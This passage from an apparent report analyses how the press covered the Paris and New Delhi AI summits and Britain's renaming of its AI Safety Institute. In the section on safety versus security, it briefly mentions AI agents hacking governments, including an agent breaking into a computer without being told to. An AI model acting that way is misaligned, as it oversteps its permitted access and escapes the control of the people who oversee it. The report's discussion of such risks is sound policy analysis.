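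But the article is less convincing when it says that Vance's speech "epitomised" the shift and that he had criticised "longtermist" thinking about AI. The passage it quotes is instead about his suspicion that large companies were asking for safety regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He objected to rules on present-day matters, such as misinformation and personal data, at least as strongly as to rules on distant ones. The article itself later describes a "major emerging crack" between his position and the summit's concern with monopolies.

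The correction was also weaker in practice than on paper. Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of current harms "notably muted" as well, and CSIS found few concrete actions in the statement. Christy Hoffman, who leads the international trade union federation UNI Global Union, warned in Paris that AI could displace many millions of workers within five years. Axios reported her warning below the executives' enthusiasm, under the label "Yes, but". If the press ignored the public-interest agenda, one reason is that the organisers gave company bosses and investors the better slots.

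MacCarthy defended the Paris summit on different grounds. In his view, politicians had adopted the term "AI safety" in 2023 because they were embarrassed to talk about extinction and afraid to dismiss it. The term then covered both the fear of losing control of AI and the practical work of testing whether models could help with weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. MacCarthy wanted to drop the talk of losing control and keep the testing. As an example of that testing, he cited the British and American institutes' joint tests of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release in late 2024. He thought Britain's decision to rename its institute, days after the summit, would make the distinction clearer.

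He was right that "safety" had become a confusing word. People who called it dead could mean the extinction debate, the testing programmes, new regulation or the summits themselves, which had different prospects in February 2025. But he divided the subject too neatly. The old agenda was less purely about extinction than either its critics or those who regretted its end suggested. Misuse for biological and cyber attacks, which he calls a "real" risk, was half of Bletchley's official agenda. He also claimed that Seoul had concentrated on safety "to the exclusion of almost all other AI concerns", although its hosts presented innovation and inclusivity as equal priorities.

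### Europe's comeback

Some coverage of Paris left safety aside. The Irish Times' *Europe tries to close the large gap as the global AI race intensifies* (2025) treated the summit as Europe's attempt to catch up. Shortly before the summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a chatbot that reportedly rivalled ChatGPT at a fraction of the cost, and the American chipmaker Nvidia had lost billions of dollars in market value. A French official who helped organise the summit told the newspaper that some players wanted to spread the message that "it is game over", and that DeepSeek had proved them wrong.

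This version has all the parts of a frame as Entman defines it. The problem is that Europe depends on foreign technology, the causes are slow procedures and too little investment, and the judgement is that Europeans should be more confident. The remedy is to build data centres and, as Macron urged, to "buy European". Macron borrowed a slogan from Trump, but his concern for sovereignty made the speech more than an imitation. He also promised to protect copyright and children, but CSIS noted that he presented these as the European model instead of fundamental rights and safety, which had been central to the EU's approach since 2020.

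Transformer described the same promotion of French industry as a government using a safety summit to advertise Mistral, a company co-founded by a former French digital minister. Both accounts were accurate about the investment drive, but they differed over whether it was the purpose of the summit.

At least one French-language article also didn't report the summit as the end of the safety agenda. The Tunisian business magazine Managers introduced the summit with Macron's €109 billion, the comparison with Stargate and the investment from the Emirates, mostly repeating the French government's own presentation. But the article appeared before Vance spoke, and one magazine in Tunis is poor evidence of what newspapers in Paris printed afterwards.

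AFP, the French news agency, reached far more readers. Its *JD Vance puts Europe, China on notice at AI summit* (2025) described a confrontation between powers to an English-speaking audience, with Vance warning Europe about regulation and China about using AI to strengthen its control. Free Malaysia Today's *Vance puts Europe, China on notice at AI summit* (2025), which has nearly the same headline and opening, said that his remarks had "punctured the unity" that France hoped to project. This account presented the speech mainly as a setback for French diplomacy and hardly mentioned the AI safety agenda.

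### After the obituary

Commentators were largely right that Paris ended the safety agenda at the summits. A year later, the New Delhi declaration did not include the word "safety", though one working group there still dealt with the subject. The summits have continued, even though European officials told CSIS in February 2025 that they were considering asking for no more of them.

Events outside the summits only partly support the view that the safety agenda was in retreat. The European Commission was withdrawing a proposed law on AI liability at the time of the Paris meeting, and Google delayed giving Gemini 2.5 Pro to British testers that spring. By December 2025, however, California had a law on frontier AI, and most signatories of the Seoul commitments had published their frameworks. Government testing also continued into 2026, though in Britain it still depended on the companies' consent.

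Public concern did not follow the summit calendar either. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, alongside reports of suicides linked to chatbots. Those reports came six months after the Paris summit was reported as the end of the safety agenda, and they gave coverage of AI's dangers a new subject unrelated to any summit.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford had expected something like this when he wrote in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the mood had shifted "and will shift again". Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought that a major security incident could revive interest in the risks, but he did not want the next summit to take them up. He advised governments to deal with them through separate, more technical channels, because he thought a summit that tried to cover everything would produce only weak compromises. On that view, it would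 matter much less that safety had disappeared from the summits if the work continued elsewhere.

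## How was the switch from "AI safety" to "AI security" reported?

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Many reporters saw the new name as a policy change made to suit Washington, while ministers insisted that the institute's work would stay the same. The institute's later work fits the ministers' account better than the early headlines, except on bias, which ministers had openly excluded from that work.

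### What the government announced

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would get a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and would assess frontier AI with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

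The government was unclear about how much was changing. Kyle promised in the press release that the work "won't change", but the same document described a "reset" and a "revitalised" institute. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security "from the start". In a written statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote of the priorities the team had "always focused on". That was only partly true, since Rishi Sunak had said when he launched the institute in 2023 that it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme.

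The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services and help scientific research. Coulter's *UK drops 'safety' in AI Security Institute rebrand* (2025), published in Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, relied on official statements and gave the deal about as much attention as the new name. The technology news site The Stack reported in *UK.gov takes a sharp right on AI governance* that the agreement was not legally binding and that the institute had tested Anthropic's model Claude only a few months earlier. The government was announcing a partnership with a company whose products its own scientists had to examine. The Stack's subheading, "Cuddles up to US, Anthropic", hinted at this problem, but the article did not discuss it further.

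### Following Washington

Axios (2025) reported the new name on 13 February, before Kyle spoke, citing unnamed sources and a statement by him. It connected the change to the Trump administration's retreat from safety and to JD Vance's speech in Paris. That evening, Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025), which drew on an advance press release, presented Britain as an ally the Americans were winning over. Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that Britain's new strategy was "falling into lockstep" with Trump's.

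It was reasonable to guess that Britain made the switch to please Washington. Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the Paris statement that week, and bias and free speech were sensitive subjects for the new US administration. But Axios, The Stack and Fortune inferred this motive from the timing and from Kyle's language, and quoted no official who confirmed it.

Axios and Bloomberg Law both quoted Kyle's most Vance-like sentence, that AI is "a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress", from the advance material. The sentence is missing from the press release on the government's website and from the published text of the speech. Reporters who wrote early therefore had a version of the announcement that sounded more American than the official record.

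The previous weekend, Kyle had also told The Times that Labour would make leading AI companies submit their models for testing before release, turning the existing voluntary agreements into law. He said he was confident Trump would not object. Vance would hardly have made such a promise, and it makes the headline on the technology site eWeek, *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (Jackson, 2025), harder to accept. But Britain still had no such law in November 2026, so sceptics were right not to treat the promise as settled policy.

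### Crime, bias and runaway AI

Publications for security professionals paid more attention to the institute's new tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* emphasised cyberattacks and online fraud, and Computer Weekly closely followed the official statement. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* was more mocking and claimed that the institute would drop "bias, free speech and the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime. The last item was plainly wrong, since the institute would still work on risks such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon.

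The complaint about bias had the firmest basis because it rested on the government's own words. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* mainly quoted two outside critics. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute recalled scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the decision "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Fortune also quoted Birtwistle, and pointed out that the government's institute had previously invited grant applications on the social effects of AI.

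Birtwistle asked who would deal with bias now, and Fortune put the question to the government but got no answer in time. Kyle (2025) answered it on 24 February, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. His department would handle bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop ways to reduce it, and through work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are using AI safely and responsibly. The government had thus moved work on bias to other programmes instead of abandoning it, though neither sounds like a replacement for a team of scientists with early access to the most powerful models.

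Fortune made a more serious mistake about loss of control, the fear that had dominated the headlines at Bletchley. Meyer wrote that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok", but Kyle said in his speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". He added that losing control of artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most mental work, "would be catastrophic". The press release does not mention loss of control, so its readers could easily have reached the same conclusion as Meyer.

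Fortune had published its article just after midnight in London, hours before the speech. It updated the article later that day to add Birtwistle's comments but left the sentence about runaway AI unchanged. The government shares the blame, since its press release mentioned fraud and child abuse but left loss of control to the speech. Kyle also made the message less clear by opening his speech by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists".

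### A new label for old work?

Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* concluded, contrary to Fortune, that the new name meant "a refocus on catastrophic and existential risks". The newsletter had called the Paris summit an embarrassing failure that same week, so it was not out to flatter governments. It agreed that Britain was mainly trying to "suck up to Trump". But it argued that campaigners were wrong in 2023 to put both bias and extreme risks under the heading "AI safety", because Republicans who disliked the work on bias then rejected AI safety as a whole. If the British called the work "security" and left bias out, it suggested, more of the research on extreme risks might survive.

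This is a good political argument, and it had the better evidence on loss of control, because Transformer quoted Hogarth as saying the institute still took that risk seriously. It also suited people who worried mainly about catastrophe. The critics in the Independent cared more about present harms and saw the announcement as a loss. The two groups had disagreed in much the same way about Bletchley.

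The changes went beyond the name. Transformer reprinted Politico's findings that the institute's website had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropped a reference to "unequal outcomes". The institute no longer listed "public accountability" among its reasons for testing models. Kyle said in Munich that the institute would test models from any country and share the results with allies, but that "we can't discuss these results publicly". The AI Now Institute objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory, which it took as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI. Closer ties with the security services could have made the institute harder for journalists to report on.

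### The American institute

The United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center is to test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also has three tasks that Kyle had not given the British institute: serving as the AI industry's main contact in the federal government, assessing foreign AI systems for hidden back doors, and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

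The two governments talked about security in nearly opposite ways. Kyle presented security as the reason to test AI. Lutnick complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security", although he kept national security testing as one of the center's duties.

Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) presented the change as another sign that the Trump administration was putting innovation first. MeriTalk, which covers US government technology, wrote that the new name "notably does not feature safety", but reported that Lutnick was not abandoning safety concerns.

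Some writers treated the British and American changes as one story. Axios (2025) did so on 20 February, before the American change had happened. Its article, headlined *How AI safety is dying in government*, linked Vance's speech, the British renaming and a plan to dismiss recently hired staff at the American institute. *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a commentary published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, later described the British change as a "sharp turn" towards American priorities and the American one as its sequel.

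The joint story is partly right, since both governments dropped the word "safety" within four months and kept testing for cyber and weapons risks. "Dying" was too strong, because the American body survived inside NIST, the federal standards agency. The story also attributes too much of the change to Trump. Axios itself had reported a week earlier that a congressional committee approved a bill in 2024, with bipartisan support, to set up a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability", so some American politicians were already looking for a different name before Trump returned to office.

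### The institute's later work and reputation

Two pieces of research that the AI Security Institute featured on its website in October 2026 help test the predictions of February 2025. In the first, researchers compared the hacking abilities of leading open AI models, which anyone can download, and closed ones, which companies keep under their control. They found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This work fits the reports of a narrower institute focused on security. But the institute published the results, including those for Chinese models, so Kyle's warning about secrecy did not apply to all of its work.

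The second was a set of large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science*. *Fortune* had therefore been wrong, at least about persuasion, to report that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks"; it had named the manipulation of public opinion as one of the social problems the institute used to study. Kyle had promised to protect "democratic values", and a definition of security that broad can include a good deal of social research.

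By autumn 2026 the institute had become more prominent within government. It now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and on 12 October it helped to issue the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine covered the measures, which included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). The magazine's headline used the institute's new word, "security", whereas the government's referred to "AI risks".

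The main doubt about the institute also changed, from whether it was studying the right dangers in 2025 to whether it had enough power to deal with them in 2026. In The House, the magazine about Parliament, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was "still fit for purpose" as calls for regulation grew. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, an opinion piece for the website Tech Policy Press, called it "highly effective" and credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but worried that it still depended on the companies' goodwill.

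### Are safety and security still different things?

In ordinary English, "safety" usually means protection from accidents and "security" protection from enemies. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, noted in its commentary *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* that Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both. The group thought the British institute would now deal only with harms that have "a clear perpetrator", such as fraud or a cyberattack. Kyle had ruled out such a limit in Munich when he warned that the danger might come "from the models themselves".

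Most headlines in February 2025 contrasted safety with security. The full headline in The Stack ended "it's all about security, not safety". Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, rejected the contrast at the time. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes him as saying that the two "go hand in hand".

The few articles from late 2026 are closer to Carson's view. Cavanaugh and Camilleri gave three reasons why founding the institute looked like a good bet: AI agents had hacked governments, terrorists had tried to turn language models into weapons, and people were calling for a pause in AI development. The terrorism is a security problem, and the calls for a pause come from the old debate about safety. The hacking can be both, because an AI agent that breaks into a government computer without being told to is both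 out of control and an intruder. Writers still separate the two words when they describe what governments did in 2025, as Opinio Juris did that November, but the distinction is much less useful for reporting a break-in like that.

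## How did the press report New Delhi's focus on development?

Almost every outlet reported that India was the first country in the Global South to host the AI summit and that it wanted to talk about development. Reporters disagreed about what that meant, and their coverage often depended more on the kind of publication they wrote for than on its country. Devex, a news site for people who work in international aid, covered tools for farmers and day-care workers. Bloomberg concentrated on Prime Minister Narendra Modi's diplomacy, and an Indian newsletter called the summit a trade fair.

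### The host's message

India's organisers arranged the programme under three themes, people, planet and progress, which they called sutras. Seven working groups covered subjects such as skills, science, and access to computing power and data. Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit begins* quoted at length the organisers' argument that a few countries and companies hold most of AI's resources, which limits the development of systems suited to other languages and cultures. In the same official text, on the website of the Embassy of India, Kathmandu, the organisers name lost jobs, bias and rising energy use as urgent problems and call for work on "both AI's promise and its perils".

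Modi was more cheerful in his speech on 19 February. In the official text, PMIndia's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he praised Indian tools for agriculture, for disabled people and for speakers of the country's many languages. He wanted developers to share their code so that millions of young people could make it "safer and better". He then said that some people see fear in AI and others see fortune, and that "India sees fortune in AI". But earlier in the speech he had asked for labels on AI-generated content, "robust oversight" and AI that is safe for children.

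### One speech, two headlines

Reporters could therefore take two different stories from Modi's speech, one about business and one about safety. The Associated Press chose business. Its report, which Newsday (2026) carried in the United States, opens with Modi pitching India as a central player in AI and quotes his invitation to "Design and develop in India". The Lebanese site Naharnet ran the same report as *Modi pitches India as global artificial intelligence hub at AI summit*. Kapoor (2026) covered the speech for DW the same day in *India AI summit*, under a headline about Modi and President Emmanuel Macron calling for safety.

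DW listed the Associated Press among its sources, so the reports differed because the outlets selected different parts of the speech. Newsday's copy left out content labels and the protection of children, while DW left out the passage about fear and fortune. The business headline is closer to the speech as a whole, because Modi spent far more time on opportunity than on danger.

Headlines on the opening day had also mentioned safety, which had lost its central place at the Paris summit a year earlier. DW published Hubenko and Kapoor's *India kicks off AI Impact Summit amid rising safety concerns* (2026), the Pakistani newspaper Dawn ran *India hosts five-day AI summit as safety concerns grow* (2026), and the Nigerian site Telegraph.ng ran *India hosts AI summit as safety concerns grow* (2026). The Dawn and Telegraph.ng articles open so similarly that they probably share an agency source.

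The three reports focused on jobs and child safety, and none opened with loss of control over AI. DW also raised deepfakes, including the sexualised images that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had produced the month before. In 2023, campaigners had complained that "safety" at Bletchley meant speculation about the distant future. By 2026, reporters were using the word for the harms those campaigners had wanted to discuss.

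### Farmers, clinics and languages

The fullest reporting on development came from Devex. In *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*, Davison (2026) described FarmerChat, a voice assistant from the non-profit Digital Green that advises small farmers in 15 languages. Another non-profit, Rocket Learning, uses WhatsApp to send teaching tips to parents and day-care workers. Lacina Koné, who runs the pan-African organisation Smart Africa, explained why local languages mattered to the delegates: "You can be smart in your own language."

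The Independent covered both development and national competition. Stuti Mishra, in *India stakes its claim in the AI race*, described a robotic arm that a technician in a remote clinic could use to scan a patient's abdomen. AI would flag anything unusual and a doctor would confirm the diagnosis. An Indian official told reporters that the country was trying to compress "decades of development into years". The headline, though, was about whether India could compete with the United States and China in the AI race.

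*The tech bros might show more humility in Delhi* (Kleinman, 2026), published by the BBC, described how developing countries were missing out. ChatGPT and Claude worked in about half of India's 22 official languages, and Google's Gemini in nine. Indian workers also label the data that American companies use to train their models, and in Chennai the average salary for this work was less than £4,000 a year. These figures showed that India was already helping to build AI but getting little of the reward.

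Kleinman's predictions about the politics were less accurate. She expected the Americans to take "more of a back seat" in New Delhi, but American executives spoke on the main stage and the White House brought a programme for exporting American AI.

The development stories had a weakness too. They relied heavily on people describing their own products, and neither Davison nor Mishra gave results showing that farmers had earned more or patients had received better care. Davison did report the problem. Iqbal Dhaliwal, who heads a research centre known for trials of anti-poverty programmes, told her that without measurement nobody knows which technologies help and which do harm. An official from the World Health Organization complained of "inflated expectation".

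### Modi as leader of the Global South

Bloomberg's *Modi's Chaotic AI Summit Showed India's Clout and Constraints* (2026) treated the development agenda mainly as a bid for influence. The report, which Pakistan's The News (2026) ran under the same headline, said Modi had given "a forceful demonstration" of India's influence. Reema Bhattacharya, a risk analyst, judged that India had succeeded in looking like the leader of the Global South, not just claiming to be. She also feared that India could become a "data colony", whose people supply data while foreign companies do the profitable work elsewhere.

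Nachiappan (2026) also read the summit as strategy in *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit*, a brief from a research institute in Singapore. Nachiappan described India as pursuing development, control over its own technology and new supply-chain partnerships together. The partnerships complicate the picture of India as a champion of the countries outside the great powers, because during the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to secure supplies of computer chips and minerals against China.

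Some Indian publications repeated the host's message with little scrutiny. Deccan Herald's *Big tech giants in attendance, India sets course for AI* reported that "everyone" from engineers to chief executives had described AI as a force for development. That was an exaggeration, since UN Secretary-General António Guterres had warned from the stage that AI could "fuel harm". The Pioneer's *India as Global South's voice in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called emerging economies "active architects" of the future. The news agency IANS was the most deferential. Its *PM Modi highlights success of AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that the prime minister had drawn attention to an article in which a member of his own government praised the summit.

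*India Hosts Global AI Impact Summit* (Chopra, 2026), an editorial in the daily Punjab Kesari, put more weight on India's place in the race with America and China. These few articles, some of them opinion pieces, can't represent India's large press, but they show that the development message could serve national pride as easily as solidarity with poorer countries.

African outlets also varied. In *Modi hosts global leaders as India AI Impact Summit opens* (2026), Kenya's Capital FM treated the opening as a diplomatic occasion and listed the leaders Modi had welcomed. In South Africa, Phasha (2026) called the move away from the Global North's "traditional power centres" a "pivotal shift".

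The Guardian in Tanzania was even more positive. IPP Media's *Shaping the rules of the algorithmic age* (2026) said on 23 February that the summit's "symbolism is matched by substance". But it described Modi's inauguration of the summit in the present tense, a week after the event, which suggests that the writer praised the summit's substance before the summit began.

The most useful African assessment, Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026), came from a research institute rather than a newspaper. It welcomed the attention to digital divides but found the governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin". The institute wrote that India had also failed to form a new coalition of middle powers, whereas the Paris summit had at least produced one on AI and the environment. It asked how countries without computing power or capital were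 supposed to "democratise" AI, a question few of the admiring articles raised.

### "Trade fair"

Many writers compared the New Delhi summit to a trade fair. TIME's *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) said that New Delhi, like Paris, was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for its host as a place for diplomacy. DW called it an "all-purpose jamboree trade fair" and Computer Weekly an "all-purpose trade show". The similar wording suggests that both drew on the same news agency report. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) made the comparison while reporting the views of unnamed policymakers. *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit*, an Indian newsletter piece from BOOM, then quoted Fortune in support.

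Some of these writers were therefore repeating one another, but the description was fair. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary by participants from the American think tank, also called the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Even the Indian government partly agreed. *India, Where the AI World Assembles* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, promoted pavilions from thirteen countries and regions and an exhibition of more than 70,000 square metres, then insisted, "This is not a trade fair alone", which implies that it was partly one.

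BOOM's reporter expressed the suspicion about money most bluntly, writing "Strip away the Sanskrit, and what remains is capex" (capital spending). The most common figure was $200 billion, but writers used it for different things. The Associated Press called it an amount India was seeking for data centres. Nolan reported that a minister expected more than this to arrive within two years, under a headline about a "$200 billion boost". Singh and colleagues wrote of more than $200 billion in investment announcements, and Research ICT Africa gave both $200 billion and $250 billion in the same article.

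Two Indian conglomerates made the largest pledges. Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035, so the two together could not provide $200 billion in two years. *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (Jett and Perlo, 2026), a report for NBC News, compared these pledges with the spending of American technology giants, which expected to spend more than $630 billion in 2026 alone, three times the two groups' combined total.

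The size of the Indian pledges also weakens a common criticism. In *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, Sinha (2026) accused the government of designing the summit to attract investment from large technology companies, particularly American ones. American companies did announce deals, but much of the money was to come from India.

Investment can also serve development. FarmerChat has to run on computers, and a country that rents them all from abroad can lose access. Priya Vora of the Digital Impact Alliance agreed that countries need computing power, but told Devex that none of it would matter "unless you're pointing AI at real problems to solve". An article that reports only the size of a data centre doesn't tell readers whether anyone is using AI that way.

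The American delegation also brought plans for development. Michael Kratsios, who led it for the White House, announced a technology branch of the Peace Corps, the American volunteer programme, and World Bank funding to help countries buy AI systems. He told delegates that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology, by which he meant American technology. A month earlier the AI Now Institute had warned that plans for "AI for development" could read like "sales pitches" to governments, and the American plans did read that way. Britain, which had started the series with a summit on safety, also promoted development by promising support for a centre to make AI work in 40 African languages.

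### Who had a say?

Critics had accused the summits of corporate capture since Bletchley, and in New Delhi the criticism concerned how the hosts treated companies. Apar Gupta, the founder of India's Internet Freedom Foundation, told DW that the summit "treats global tech companies as equals to national governments". *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit* (Krishnan, 2026) quoted the complaint near the end, after a long discussion of India's new deepfake rules. Sinha used an analysis by Gupta's organisation to argue that the promise to "democratise" AI had created little extra room on the programme for privacy, discrimination or the sharing of wealth.

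A system can reach hundreds of millions of people, as the host wanted, and still leave a few large companies in charge. The AI Now Institute gave India's digital payments system as an example. Officials showed it to visitors as one of the country's successes, and Macron praised it for handling 20 billion transactions a month. It runs on open technical standards that any company can use, but the institute pointed out that Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe dominate it.

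The summit was more open than its predecessors in that the public could attend. India's top technology official, S. Krishnan, said this was a deliberate attempt to democratise the summit. Claire Melamed of the UN Foundation enjoyed meeting young Indians who were using AI for businesses and social projects. Estimates of attendance ranged from 250,000 to 600,000.

People admitted to the summit did not gain much influence, however. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reported that organisers had kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives spoke. The summit's only all-women panel, which included the journalist Karen Hao, was held in a distant room in the last session of the last day. The summit overlapped with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept other people away. Perrigo noticed that the heads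 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke to a hall more than half empty because officials had restricted entry at short notice.

Several participants described the summit as divided in two. Latif (2026) wrote of "two conferences happening in the same city" in *What the India AI summit taught us*, an opinion piece for The National in the United Arab Emirates. Brock called the summit "a game of two halves" in *On the ground at India's AI Impact Summit* and praised the inclusive first days. Reporters who spent the week with chief executives and those who spent it in the exhibition halls could honestly give very different accounts of how democratic the summit was.

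Critics also compared the slogan, "Welfare for all, happiness of all", with India's conduct at home. Computer Weekly reported that the state of Maharashtra was developing an AI tool to identify "suspected Bangladeshis" from their speech. BOOM's reporter recalled a 13-year-old girl in the state of Jharkhand whom a data-entry error had shut out of the national education database. These examples were relevant to the summit because India was offering its digital services as a model for other countries.

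### Had earlier summits ignored most of the world?

Defenders of the summit thought its critics were judging it by the priorities of rich countries. *India AI Impact Summit and rise of development-first AI* (2026), a column in the regional newspaper The Goan, makes this case most clearly. The columnist argued that Europeans see harm from AI as a violation of rights, while the Americans and British see it as a threat to security. For large developing economies, the columnist wrote, harm is "the opportunity cost of underdevelopment", so the most dangerous AI may be the one that people can't afford or that doesn't work in their language. Shrivastav made a similar argument in *New Delhi Architectures a 'Global South' Blueprint for Sovereign AI*, published in Jammu's Daily Excelsior.

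The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Kleinman quoted, provides good evidence of the exclusion they describe. It found that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Singh and colleagues argued that New Delhi had made development a legitimate organising principle for cooperation on AI, instead of something to discuss after safety. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told TIME that no credible Western summit would have used India's slogan. She liked the slogan because it made it "credible to talk about happiness, welfare, and flourishing".

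The claim that earlier summits ignored the Global South is truer of some than of others. India, Brazil and South Africa were missing from the leaders' declaration in Seoul, but India had signed the Bletchley declaration and co-chaired the Paris summit, where the final statement dealt with digital divides. Two descriptions of Paris made the New Delhi summit look more original than it was. The columnist in The Goan wrote that Paris had "extended" Bletchley's logic of caution, although the French hosts had largely abandoned it, and Krishnan told DW's readers that Paris was about coordination "among advanced economies".

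### Safety on the programme

According to Singh and colleagues, the summit's working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of resources for testing and deploying AI in the Global South. Research ICT Africa lists what seems to be the same project among the summit's results as the "Trusted AI Commons". If it is the same, the project continued, but the word "safety" was dropped from its name between the proposal and the announcement.

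A Brookings commentary gave other examples of attention to safety in New Delhi under the heading "AI safety abides". Panels discussed how to test models that are too capable for existing tests, and how companies should report on their safety work. Some of this, however, took place at side events, as it had in Paris.

Thirteen companies also voluntarily promised in New Delhi to publish anonymous data on how people use AI and to test their models better in neglected languages and cultures. Perrigo observed that the promises did not overtly mention earlier summits' work on risk. Amlan Mohanty, a fellow at Carnegie India who advises the government, told NBC that the promises reflected "a very expansive view of what safety means", which included jobs.

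Mohanty had a point about languages, because a chatbot that gives sound medical advice in English and dangerous advice in Tamil is unsafe, and a company that tests only in English will not find out. Usage data has less to do with what most people mean by safety, although even Sinha thought it could be valuable to policymakers. Neither promise replaces the Seoul commitments on severe risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that delegates had discussed loss of control and child safety "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks were missing from the official outcome. Stuart Russell, who had condemned the draft statement in Paris, was more hopeful, calling it "a good sign" that companies had promised anything.

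Counting the sessions on safety could overstate how seriously India took the subject, because a place on the programme did not guarantee a serious discussion. BOOM's reporter attended a session on AI and children at which an official from India's child-rights commission began by describing a child who had died by suicide after becoming emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. He then said the commission's mental health helpline could not find enough volunteers and would replace them with AI, and the audience seemed to be nodding.

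### A choice between safety and development?

The opposition between safety and development came from politicians rather than reporters. Modi contrasted fear with fortune, and Kratsios went further, saying that a focus on safety "inhibits a competitive ecosystem". Some journalists reinforced the contrast. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), in the American newsletter DeepLearning.AI, welcomed a "decisive shift" from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits. Yet in New Delhi, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted early forms of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a couple of years, and warned of a possible global dictatorship.

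Many speakers rejected the choice between safety and development. In their view, a tool that harms the people it is meant to help has failed as development. Guy Parmelin, the president of Switzerland, said that responsible AI makes innovation possible. Arnav Joshi, a technology lawyer, told DW that India could become a global power in AI if it balanced growth with "safety, fairness, transparency, and legal accountability". Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance, told Devex that developing countries were asking how to build "safe, inclusive, trustworthy and useful technologies". Research ICT Africa wanted more work on safety, as long as it covered the hatred, discrimination and election interference that people in its region already face.

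The two aims can conflict, most clearly over open-source AI. Developers can adapt an open model to a local language and run it cheaply, so many developing countries want such models. Mozilla, which promotes open software, complained in *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) that people at Bletchley had "vilified" open-source AI as a security risk, and was delighted by its reception in New Delhi. Modi argued that openness makes AI safer because more people can improve the code. That is often true of ordinary software faults, but a developer can't recall an open model once criminals have copied it, and the AI Security Institute's tests showed that recent open models are not far behind closed ones at hacking. The press gave this disagreement much less attention than the slogans on either side.

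Slowing AI down is another possible source of conflict. The columnist in The Goan thought policymakers in New Delhi or Nairobi could see calls for a pause as an attempt by rich countries to protect their lead. Adams shares the concern that a few countries make the rules for everyone, but she told Devex, "I don't see why the technology can't slow down," and asked whose idea of its speed everyone was listening to.

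## Why did a robot dog, queues and a photograph take over coverage of New Delhi?

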